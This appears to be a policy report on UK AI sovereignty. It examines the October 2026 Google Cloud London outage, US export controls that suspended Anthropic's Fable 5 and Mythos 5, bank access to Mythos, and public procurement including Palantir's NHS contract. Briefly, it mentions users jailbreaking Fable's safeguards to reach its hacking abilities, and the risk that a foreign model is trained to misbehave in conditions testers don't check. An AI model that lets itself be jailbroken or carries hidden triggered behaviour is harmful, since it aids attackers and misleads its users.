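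A valued customer is in a much better position than a vassal, because it gets a good product and can usually take its business elsewhere. But it has limited say over what the supplier makes and earns none of the profit. The council was worried about Britain's influence and income, as well as the risk of a supplier cutting it off. It defined AI sovereignty as having enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet the country's goals, capture economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure (EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026)). This definition does not require British ownership. The word "enough" is vague, so two ministers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether Britain already meets it.

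The council recommended that the government map Britain's AI infrastructure, appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also wanted public services to test British models, including in healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the leading foreign ones.

The map would help ministers decide where Britain needs its own capability, where it can accept dependence, and where it could credibly lead. Dependence might be acceptable for software that takes minutes at council meetings, while intelligence analysis might need a national capability. Britain could aim to lead in chip design, an industry the science council has separately urged ministers to build up. Sorting AI this way would stop people from treating every foreign product as equally dangerous.

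The exercise resembles the Conservatives' "own-collaborate-access" framework. MPs on the Commons science committee said the Labour government had not referred to that framework in any of its publications, Times Higher Education reported. Britain also had no list of countries with which it would cooperate. While he was still Prime Minister, Starmer objected that publishing a list of technologies in need of investment would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors".

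Starmer's objection justifies keeping parts of the map secret, but it does not justify going without one. The government could classify the details of a weak point in the electricity system and still publish the rules it uses to sort technologies. Too much secrecy would defeat the map's purpose, because hospital managers need to know the rules to follow them, and start-ups need to know what to build.

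Lord Vallance's role as chair of the AI Taskforce differs from that of the coordinator the council wanted. Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce* lists the Taskforce's aims as transforming public services, unlocking growth and delivering the Prime Minister's AI agenda. Coordinating investment would require authority over money held by several departments. The government announced his appointment on 24 July, in the same month as the council's letter, so the dates don't show whether the advice influenced it.

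The trials are the most practical of the council's proposals. A hospital could compare a British model with the American one it already uses, on the same records and with the same doctors checking the results. If the British model did worse, the hospital could keep its existing supplier and would have lost little. If it did well, its maker would have the evidence it needed to persuade other hospitals. Trials therefore carry much less risk than ordering public bodies to buy British.

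The council suggested setting aside national supercomputing capacity for the trials and asking ministers to consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The institute is also a member of Cosine's coalition. Its open-source model could compete with Cosine's, because a hospital that can download a good open model has less reason to pay Cosine for one.

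Ministers have already started something similar. The first competitions in the government's £100 million procurement scheme invite British start-ups to work on problems such as cyber and national security and NHS waiting lists, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt launches Sovereign AI R&D Procurement competitions*. These problems overlap closely with the areas the council picked for trials. The scheme could help a start-up develop a working product, but the company would still need hospitals to buy it.

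The government had previously been vague about an overall plan. In April, Narayan (2026) told the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who had called the March debate on technology sovereignty, that the subject was "complex and multifaceted" and that the government had set out its approach "in various settings". The council's proposal would bring those scattered statements into one plan and make somebody responsible for it.

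### Money, coordination or both

UKAI and the signatories of Cosine's letter asked for both money and a national strategy, though only the signatories asked for as much as £20 billion. The council put more weight on coordination. It recommended investment in skills, data and public trust, but wanted ministers to decide first which capabilities mattered. The Bennett School mainly wanted the government to connect its existing policies and use money that public bodies would spend on AI anyway. Bracken mainly called for more care inside each organisation, rather than a fund or a coordinator.

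The groups whose members could win contracts asked for the most money, which is a reason to be cautious about the sums. But universities also benefit from AI spending, and Cambridge, where the Bennett School is based, hosts two of the public supercomputers. The school's emphasis on coordination is more persuasive because it could easily have asked for another supercomputer.

The council does not represent AI companies, and its advice also supports UKAI's complaint, reported by Woollacott, that policy was too fragmented. Press coverage may exaggerate how suddenly this concern arose, because City AM published Bracken's warning, the executives' letter, the council's advice and UKAI's statement within five weeks, all under Koopman's byline. The council had written in July and the Bennett School the previous November, so the idea predates that autumn's lobbying.

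The groups disagree most about what to do first. If ministers promised £20 billion before they had a map, they might build data centres and then discover that hospitals lacked the engineers to move patient records from one model to another. But mapping could become an excuse for delay, and the council called for urgency. Ministers could begin the hospital trials and require a tested backup for critical systems while officials finished the map.

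## The Google Cloud outage of 20 October 2026

The outage began with a fault in an underground cable in Britain, though UKAI blamed it on reliance on a few overseas providers. The fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London early on a Tuesday morning, and customers had trouble for about six hours. Google Cloud (2026) explained in its final incident report how the site lost power and why its backups failed. This is Google's own account, but the company admits enough mistakes to make it fairly credible.

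### How the site lost power

Google divides its London region into three zones, a, b and c, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The site serving zone b normally has two mains cables, A and B. It also has a standby mains connection, diesel generators, and batteries that last about five minutes while the generators start. On 14 October engineers found problems during a routine generator test, and they disconnected cable B for repairs, leaving the site running on cable A alone.

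Cable A failed at 06:53 on 20 October. The generators should have started automatically, but the sensors that checked for mains power were on the wrong side of the switch that the engineers had opened. Cable B was still live as far as that switch, so the control system registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it did not start them either. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the system blocked them for the same reason, and the batteries ran out at 07:00.

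Staff then connected the standby supply, and the data halls had power again by 08:20. Most of the outage came after that, because the sudden shutdown had left many storage devices needing recovery and engineers held back other services to avoid losing data. Google dates the end of the main disruption to 13:08, when 99.5% of its virtual machines (the rented computers that customers use) were working. Press reports gave other durations, including almost eight hours in EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026), which apparently counted until Google closed the incident.

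Google's engineers received their first alerts at 07:04, but the company did not post a public notice until 09:35. It first suggested moving work to another location at 10:24, according to the updates in Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). Customers deciding whether to start their own emergency plans therefore had no official information for more than two hours. Google has since promised to automate these notices.

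### Why the other zones did not take over

Customers who kept everything in zone b could expect to lose service when it failed, but several services that Google designs to survive the loss of a zone also failed. Work moving out of zone b used up the spare capacity in the other two zones. Some control systems in those zones also kept sending requests to equipment that had no power, and stalled while waiting for replies.

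Apigee, a Google product that manages traffic between applications, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to work. A configuration error had put two of the three in zone b. Some databases couldn't switch over because the storage they depended on had not properly detected the failure. Bigtable, another database product, worked as designed and moved customers to their copies in other zones.

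The shortage of capacity is harder to fix than a configuration error. A company that needs 100 servers can rent 50 in each of three zones and still have enough if any one zone fails, but it pays for 150. It could instead rent 100 and plan to rent more in an emergency. That works when no one else needs extra servers, but when a whole zone fails, the other customers in that zone need the same spare machines. Google gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity.

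### Who was affected

Revolut, a British digital bank, had some of the worst problems. Ingham (2026) reported in *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* that the bank had confirmed trouble with card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, trading and sign-ins. Lloyds said its app was working but some customers were having difficulty with certain online services. The delivery company DPD and the property website Rightmove also had problems.

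The evidence that the outage affected public services is weaker. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* listed NHS England and Royal Mail among the services with problems reported on Downdetector, a website that relies partly on user complaints. Royal Mail said letter and parcel deliveries were unaffected. NHS England did not immediately comment.

UKAI's statement that the outage affected courts is unproven. HM Courts & Tribunals Service reported problems that day with its video platform, which some remote hearings use, but Ingham wrote that it was unclear whether Google was the cause. UKAI was right about banks and businesses, but should have said that courts may have been affected.

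Google found no impact on its own systems outside the London region, but customers abroad could still lose services that ran in that region. EconoTimes reported that Revolut listed 27 services in Singapore as partially unavailable. Other countries can therefore depend on infrastructure in Britain, too.

The affected products included Google's speech-to-text service and a tool for building chatbots, so a doctor's dictation assistant could have stopped working. But people mostly noticed problems with payments and logins. The outage is better evidence about the cloud layer of the AI stack than about AI models.

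### What the outage proves about ownership

The failed equipment was in London, so keeping data and machines in Britain did not prevent the failure. British ownership would not have repaired the cable or moved the sensors either. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, had a power failure in March 2026 when its electricity supplier's maintenance went wrong, according to the company's *Incident post-mortem analysis*. In June a power problem at another company's site disrupted the payments firm Worldpay and left pubs and shops taking only cash during an England World Cup match, Ingham reported.

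The outage is good evidence of concentration risk, but to get from there to a danger of foreign ownership, UKAI needed another argument.

The best one starts with the site's two controllers, which gave no extra protection because both used the same sensors. Similarly, a bank that uses both Google and Amazon has two suppliers, but both are subject to American law. One can take over if a cable fails at the other, but the bank would lose both at once if an American government ordered them to stop serving it. Foreign ownership is therefore a form of concentration, because one decision could remove several suppliers that look independent. The six-hour outage gives some idea of the damage, but a deliberate cut-off could last much longer, with no engineers trying to end it.

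This is a serious argument, but the outage supports only the part about damage. It is no evidence that an American government would give such an order. The argument also justifies only a fallback outside American control for the few services the country cannot do without, which is narrower than British ownership of the cloud. A bank that moved everything to one British provider would be safer from an American order but just as exposed to a bad cable. It would perhaps be more exposed, because Google's customers can move to its regions in other countries, while a small provider may have only one or two sites.

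### Spreading the risk, and why firms often don't

An organisation can spread its work across zones, regions or providers. Each step protects it against a larger failure and generally costs more.

| Arrangement | What it can survive | Result on 20 October | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | A broken server | Failed if the zone was b | Little |
| Several zones in one region | The loss of one zone | Worked for some customers and not others | Spare servers |
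| Several regions, one provider | The loss of a region | Should have kept working | A second copy of the data and slower links |
| Several providers | The loss of a provider | Should have kept working | Building, testing and staffing two systems |

A second Google region would have been enough to protect a customer from this fault. But a rule that data must stay in Britain could prevent a customer from using a region in the Netherlands, so data residency rules can make an organisation less resilient. A second provider protects against more risks, including a commercial dispute or a supplier's withdrawal, but not against a fault in a component that both systems share. In 2024 a faulty update from the cyber security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Renting those computers from two cloud providers would not have helped if the update reached both.

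Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Form3, a payments technology company, runs its services on several clouds at once. Few firms have such a strong reason to do this. Each cloud has its own databases, security settings and tools, so engineers have to adapt an application for each one and keep the versions consistent. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* lists this work among the concerns that led Ofcom, the communications regulator, to ask for an investigation of the cloud market. Another concern was egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data out.

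Many firms may be right not to pay for a second cloud. Suppose a retailer loses £50,000 for each hour offline and expects a six-hour outage once every three years. It loses an average of £100,000 a year. If a second cloud costs £400,000 a year, the retailer saves money by accepting the outages. These figures are invented, but a finance director would make much the same comparison.

The comparison leaves out other people's losses. When a bank's payments fail, shops lose sales and customers cannot pay, but the bank bears only part of that cost. Each bank can therefore make a sensible decision for itself and still buy less protection than the country needs. This is a good reason for regulators to step in, whoever owns the cloud.

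### The competition authority and the cloud market

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took up Ofcom's referral in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, with Google a distant third. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority published commitments by Amazon Web Services and Microsoft*, the CMA concluded that both companies held significant market power, and that egress fees and technical barriers made it harder for customers to switch or to use several clouds.

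The October outage disrupted several banks in one morning, even though Google is the smallest of the three big cloud providers. A comparable failure at AWS or Microsoft could be considerably worse.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose specific rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* described as non-binding. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, complained in its *2026 CMA investigation* that "we chose subservience". Civo competes with both American companies and would gain from tougher rules, but it is reasonable to doubt promises that a regulator cannot enforce.

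The commitments have produced some results. On 16 October, four days before the outage, the CMA said that both companies had connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

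Free switching helps a customer who leaves once, but a bank that keeps a live copy of its records on a second cloud has to send data there all the time. Under the terms it announced in March, AWS charges for these transfers at cost, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. That should make a backup cheaper to run, but the bank still needs engineers who understand both systems.

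The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, including Windows and Office. It wants to examine the terms on which Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds, and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

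### Financial regulators and critical third parties

Britain's financial regulators were already supervising Google Cloud when the outage happened. The Treasury had designated it, along with AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, as a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

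The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee these suppliers and can demand information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. The regulators have an obvious reason to examine Google's delay in posting a public notice, although Google may have contacted banks privately first.

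Oversight had lasted only three months, which was too short a time to judge the regime by one outage. A regulator could reasonably ask for tests in which engineers cut the mains supply and check that the generators start, and Google has now carried out such tests itself. The regime is meant to make large suppliers more reliable, but it does not require banks to use more suppliers. Banks remain responsible for their own backup plans.

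On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, Wraight reported. Form3 is a London company that spreads its work across several clouds, but the Treasury still considers it a potential point of failure because so many financial firms could depend on it.

The regime covers only services to the financial sector. The regulators can question Google about Revolut's card payments, but not about a cloud failure that stops a hospital's records system or a court's video hearings. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine, so a bank that builds its work around one of their models has to manage that dependence itself.

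## When a foreign company or government withholds access

The word "vassal" suggests a deliberate refusal of service, rather than an accident like the Google outage. Three recent cases give some idea of how a refusal might happen: American sanctions on a British prosecutor, Anthropic's decision to reserve a model for selected organisations, and an American order that cut off all foreigners' access to two models. All three affected British people or businesses, but none was aimed at Britain.

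### The routes to a refusal

In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) argued that the American government could use sanctions, export controls and cloud providers' terms of use as a "kill switch". A supplier can also act alone by holding back a product or changing its price or terms.

| Route | Who decides | What the customer loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The American president | Dealings with American suppliers | A prosecutor's email account, 2025 |
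| Export controls on chips | The US Commerce Department | New deliveries | Mainly used against China |
| Export controls on models | The US Commerce Department | Access to the model, within hours | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| A release decision | The supplier | A new model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| New prices or terms | The supplier | The old bargain | Data retention for Fable 5, June 2026 |

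Sanctions use the president's emergency economic powers to forbid Americans to do business with a named person or organisation. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. If the department stopped chip sales to Britain, the chips already in British data centres would keep working, and the country would fall behind over several years. If a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can cut off access the same day.

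Customers can also lose access when a company changes its terms, though this attracts less attention than a refusal of service. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A hospital whose rules forbid suppliers to keep patient data would have to do without the model.

### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's British chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, by an executive order of 6 February 2025, according to JusticeInfo. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address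 and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Quell's sources were court staff, and Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

Microsoft later disputed this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court, heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported. The company also apologised to the Commons Business and Trade Committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case and asked to correct the record. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft maintains that the court itself decided who could use its accounts. Critics thought the case showed that Europe urgently needed alternatives to American suppliers, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*.

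The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Microsoft denies cutting off the court, while the critics complain mainly about what happened to Khan. Nobody disputes that he lost his account after the American government sanctioned him. If the court did disconnect him, it presumably feared that keeping his account open would put the rest of its service at risk. That would make sanctions more powerful, because an institution would be enforcing them against its own staff.

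The court kept its Microsoft services, so the case is not a precedent for shutting down a whole institution. Switching email providers is also fairly easy. Khan would have had much more trouble replacing an AI system that held years of case files.

Quell also reported that Khan had lost access to his bank accounts in Britain. The banks may have worried about their own dealings with the United States, which would give even a British-owned bank a reason to comply with American sanctions. A British cloud company with American customers could face the same pressure. British ownership is therefore not enough to protect against sanctions. A supplier also needs to be able to manage without American business.

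### Claude Mythos Preview and the British banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to The Paypers. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

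The American bank JPMorgan was in the first group. *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (O'Donoghue) reported that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were still asking for access later that month. Anthropic planned to extend the programme to British financial institutions, but progress was slow. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and an AI adviser appointed by the Treasury, told Reuters that by 14 July only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, and that most of those were the British operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said the week before that the big lenders still had no date for getting access.

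In April Anthropic chose who could use the model. By July it was coordinating any expansion of access with the American government, so a British bank needed approval from both.

Anthropic's caution was reasonable, since a general release could have helped criminals as much as banks. A British developer might have restricted the model too, but it would probably have given British banks earlier access. This is a disadvantage of depending on foreign companies, but how much it matters is hard to measure, partly because banks can do a lot to protect themselves without Mythos. A minister told the Lords in June that many basic security measures make attacks by such models less effective.

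Competition also helped. Kleinman's *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer* reports that OpenAI offered nine major British banks its own security tool, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic was still denying them access to Mythos. A second American supplier can therefore be a good remedy when the first makes an unwelcome commercial decision.

The British government had much better access than the banks. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a marked improvement in simulated cyber-attacks that take many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It also tested the two models that followed in June. The minister told Parliament that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have them before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The tests helped officials advise companies on their defences, but banks could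 not use the results to repair their own software.

Even the UK AI Security Institute's access to models depended on companies' consent. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which had not happened before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the American government would review frontier models in future. One peer had already asked ministers for a legal power to delay or prevent launches in Britain. Such a power could keep an untested model off the British market, but it couldn't force a foreign company to supply its models.

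### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, at 5.21pm in Washington and late on Friday evening in Britain, Anthropic received an order from the American government to suspend access to both models, its two strongest, for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable them for everyone to comply. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

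Officials believed that users could jailbreak Fable, meaning get round its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Another official said the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. British customers lost access to the models regardless of whether the officials or Anthropic were right.

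This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that the order could also reach people who used the models through other companies' software. A hospital might therefore have lost part of a product it had bought from a British firm, without knowing that the product relied on Fable.

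*Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Downing Street spent several days lobbying for a British exemption, and cites a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of one. The government denied that Starmer had asked for one, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026). Britain did not get special treatment.

For the first fortnight, American companies were without the models too, and one peer told the Lords that there was therefore "no sinister or hidden agenda". On 26 June, however, the American government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). For the next four days, some American organisations had access while British ones did not.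 The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The lost models were also very new. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available, so most British businesses could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. An order also covering the older models would have done far more damage, because companies had had time to build their work around them. Nothing in the law firm's account suggests that the same power could not be used to withhold those models.

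A second American supplier would have helped less this time, because OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in the same month, reportedly at the White House's request. A British bank with contracts at both companies could have been unable to use the newest models from either, although it would still have had GPT-5.5. This supports the concern that one government could restrict several suppliers at once.

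### What Britain's agreements promise

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The first two mostly cover using AI in public services and cooperating on security. The Google DeepMind agreement comes closest to promising access, because it offers British scientists priority use of some of the company's research tools. But all three are statements of intent, and none guarantees that Britain can keep using a model.

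The Anthropic memorandum did not prevent the shutdown in June or oblige the company to submit its new model in September. A binding contract might have secured the September test, but it would have been little use in June, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops for legal reasons.

The University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. This is the right approach, since the American government issued the June order and only it could promise not to repeat it. But the promise would probably include an exception for national security, which was the reason for the order. A notice period may be more realistic. A peer said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' warning, and even a week would let a hospital test a replacement. Leaders also discussed a scheme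 for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in June, according to Chatham House. Britain could plausibly join, but the American government would still decide which countries to trust.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model running on a hospital's own machines. If the hospital runs the model on Amazon's cloud instead, an American order could still cut off its access. The hospital also needs to download the model, prepare the machines and train its staff before anything goes wrong.

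*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that people often say the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, but that the evidence for this is disputed. Some open models have come close to the leaders on cyber security tests, although closed models still seem better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. A hospital that summarises patient records could use an older model with little loss. A bank trying to find its security weaknesses before criminals do has much more reason to want the newest one. Open-weight models are therefore a good fallback for most everyday work, but a poor one for the security work that made British banks want Mythos.

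The best downloadable models are also Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. In the June debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said that Britain should not rely on Chinese models "for obvious reasons". He did not list the reasons, but two plausible ones are that a developer could train a model to behave badly in circumstances that testers don't think to check, and that it could stop publishing new versions. A hospital can prevent a model from sending records to China by running it without an internet connection, but it could still get poor or manipulated answers.

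Lord Tarassenko's alternative is the British model that the Turing Institute has proposed, which he said would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model at that price would probably be well behind the frontier, but a fallback does not have to be the best model. Rees suggested building relationships with AI companies in France and China. France's Mistral publishes some of its models openly, so Britain could keep copies of those too.

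Any of these models would still need imported chips. The chips already installed in Britain could keep a few essential services running during a dispute, but they could not serve every British user of American AI. Britain could not quickly buy more if the dispute extended to chips.

### Whether American suppliers can afford to cut Britain off

The Trump administration issued the June order despite its clear interest in keeping foreign customers. That weakens the usual reply to concerns about losing access, which is that American companies would lose revenue and trust by cutting off an ally. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explained that the president had created a programme in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argued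 that the order damaged America's hopes of exporting its AI.

That interest may have helped end the order after 18 days, but there is little evidence that it did. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a different reason, saying the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on its security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). If officials had stayed worried, the loss of exports might not have changed their minds.

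Lost sales matter more to the companies. Anthropic objected to the order in public and tried to have it lifted. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend their services. But a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic obeyed the order within hours even though it thought the order was wrong. Companies also sometimes choose to give up sales, as Anthropic did in April when it declined to sell its best model to the public.

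The argument is much stronger against a long and general cut-off aimed at Britain. American companies would lose all their British customers, and other allies would start looking for new suppliers. An adviser to the British government recommended French and Chinese suppliers after a far smaller dispute. None of the three cases comes close to such a cut-off, and none shows the American government using AI to extract a concession from Britain.

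Shorter interruptions are much more likely. The American government could again restrict the newest models for its own reasons, with little thought for the British organisations that use them. Keeping an older model ready for such an interruption costs far less than building a British rival to Anthropic.

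## Who wins the government's technology contracts

UKAI's longest-running complaint is that public bodies mostly buy from big foreign companies and leave British firms without a first large customer. Small suppliers face serious obstacles, but most of these have more to do with their size than their nationality. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of this spending goes abroad.

### What the £26 billion covers

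People who want the government to buy British often cite the £26 billion a year that the public sector spends on technology. Oliver Shaw, who runs the software company Orgvue, told TechRound that ministers should use that budget more deliberately to help innovative British firms. The £26 billion is an estimate for 2023 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). Central government spent £11 billion, the NHS £8 billion and local government £5 billion, and police forces, transport bodies and others spent the rest.

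About £5 billion of the £26 billion was spent on the public sector's own digital staff. Outside suppliers received the other £21 billion, but £14.5 billion of that went to contractors, consultants and companies that run IT systems for public bodies. That leaves roughly £6.5 billion for everything else, including software and equipment that public bodies buy directly. A start-up selling an AI product is therefore competing for much less than £26 billion, although some of the money paid to IT contractors is also spent on software.

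Other estimates are lower because they count different things. *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, put digital procurement at £14 billion or more. The *Tech Titans Report 2025*, from the procurement data company Tussell and the trade body techUK, counted £19.6 billion of direct payments.

| Annual figure | What it counts |
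|---|---|
| £26 billion | All public sector technology spending in 2023, including staff |
| £21 billion | The part of the £26 billion that went to outside suppliers |
| £19.6 billion | Direct payments to technology firms in 2023–24 |
| At least £14 billion | Digital procurement by central and devolved government |
| £9 billion | Digital purchases through the Crown Commercial Service's agreements in 2022–23 |

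None of these figures measures the share going to foreign suppliers. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government would start measuring how far public services depend on foreign cloud technology. Tussell and techUK offer a partial answer, having found that domestic companies' share of the revenue of the largest technology suppliers fell from 45% to 42% in four years. Civo's Mark Boost claims in *£2bn for UK tech*, without giving a source, that American cloud giants have won more than £15 billion of British software contracts since 2020.

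Even a full list of contracts by supplier nationality would understate the reliance on foreign technology. Computer Weekly reported that the NHS is the biggest public-sector customer of Bytes and Softcat. Both are British resellers, and much of what they sell is American software. If a hospital bought Microsoft licences from Bytes, the list would count the contract as British.

Spending on AI is a small part of the total. Think Digital Partners (2025) put public sector AI contracts at £3.45 billion and quoted Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State, who said the government was largely buying technical support instead of software. British consultancies can compete for that work, but it doesn't give British AI companies customers for their products.

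### Palantir and the NHS

The best-known dispute about a foreign supplier concerns the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects records that hospitals hold in separate systems. A hospital can use it, for example, to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group led by Palantir. The group also includes Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS, an NHS support body.

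The contract commits the NHS to only three years, from March 2024, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. Ministers can then extend it by two years, and after that by one year at a time until March 2031. Each hospital trust controls who can see the data in its own version of the platform. Palantir must keep the data in Britain and may not sell it or train AI models on it.

The platform runs on Foundry, an existing Palantir product, and Palantir keeps the rights to it. The NHS owns what it commissioned, including a common data model that sets out how to describe things such as appointments and beds. If Palantir left, a hospital would keep the data model and its patient records, which stay in its own systems. But it would need a new program to schedule its operating theatres, and NHS staff would have to adapt or rebuild tools they had made for Foundry.

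NHS England says it has avoided lock-in because it can export its data at any time and the contract sets out how to move to another supplier. Thirty-three MPs signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), complaining of a subscription without "real ownership". Both descriptions are accurate, but exporting data is easier than the rest of the move. Trusts that use the platform would also have to retrain staff and test a replacement while still treating patients. By June, 168 trusts had signed up, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

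Ministers could have ended Palantir's NHS contract in March 2027 by notifying the company before the end of 2026. Two select committees urged them to do so, according to Powell's briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026). But a government review concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, Novara Media reported in *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced an extension to 2029, calling it "a bridge, not the destination".

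The extended contract may not leave enough time to change supplier. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. The contract ends in March 2029, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). If officials start in July 2027, they will choose a supplier in about January 2029. That leaves two or three months for the move, and ministers thought four months was too short. If officials start after September, they will choose a supplier after the contract has ended. However, the 18 months may include some of the move, and ministers could extend the contract again.

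Campaigners say the NHS could have left its Palantir contract sooner. *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports a claim by the legal campaign group Foxglove that Palantir would have had to provide up to 24 months of support after a termination. If so, ministers could have used the break clause and still kept the platform running until early 2029. Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) complained in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers chose to continue the contract instead. An early termination would have made Palantir's departure more certain, but the NHS would still have needed a replacement by about the same date.

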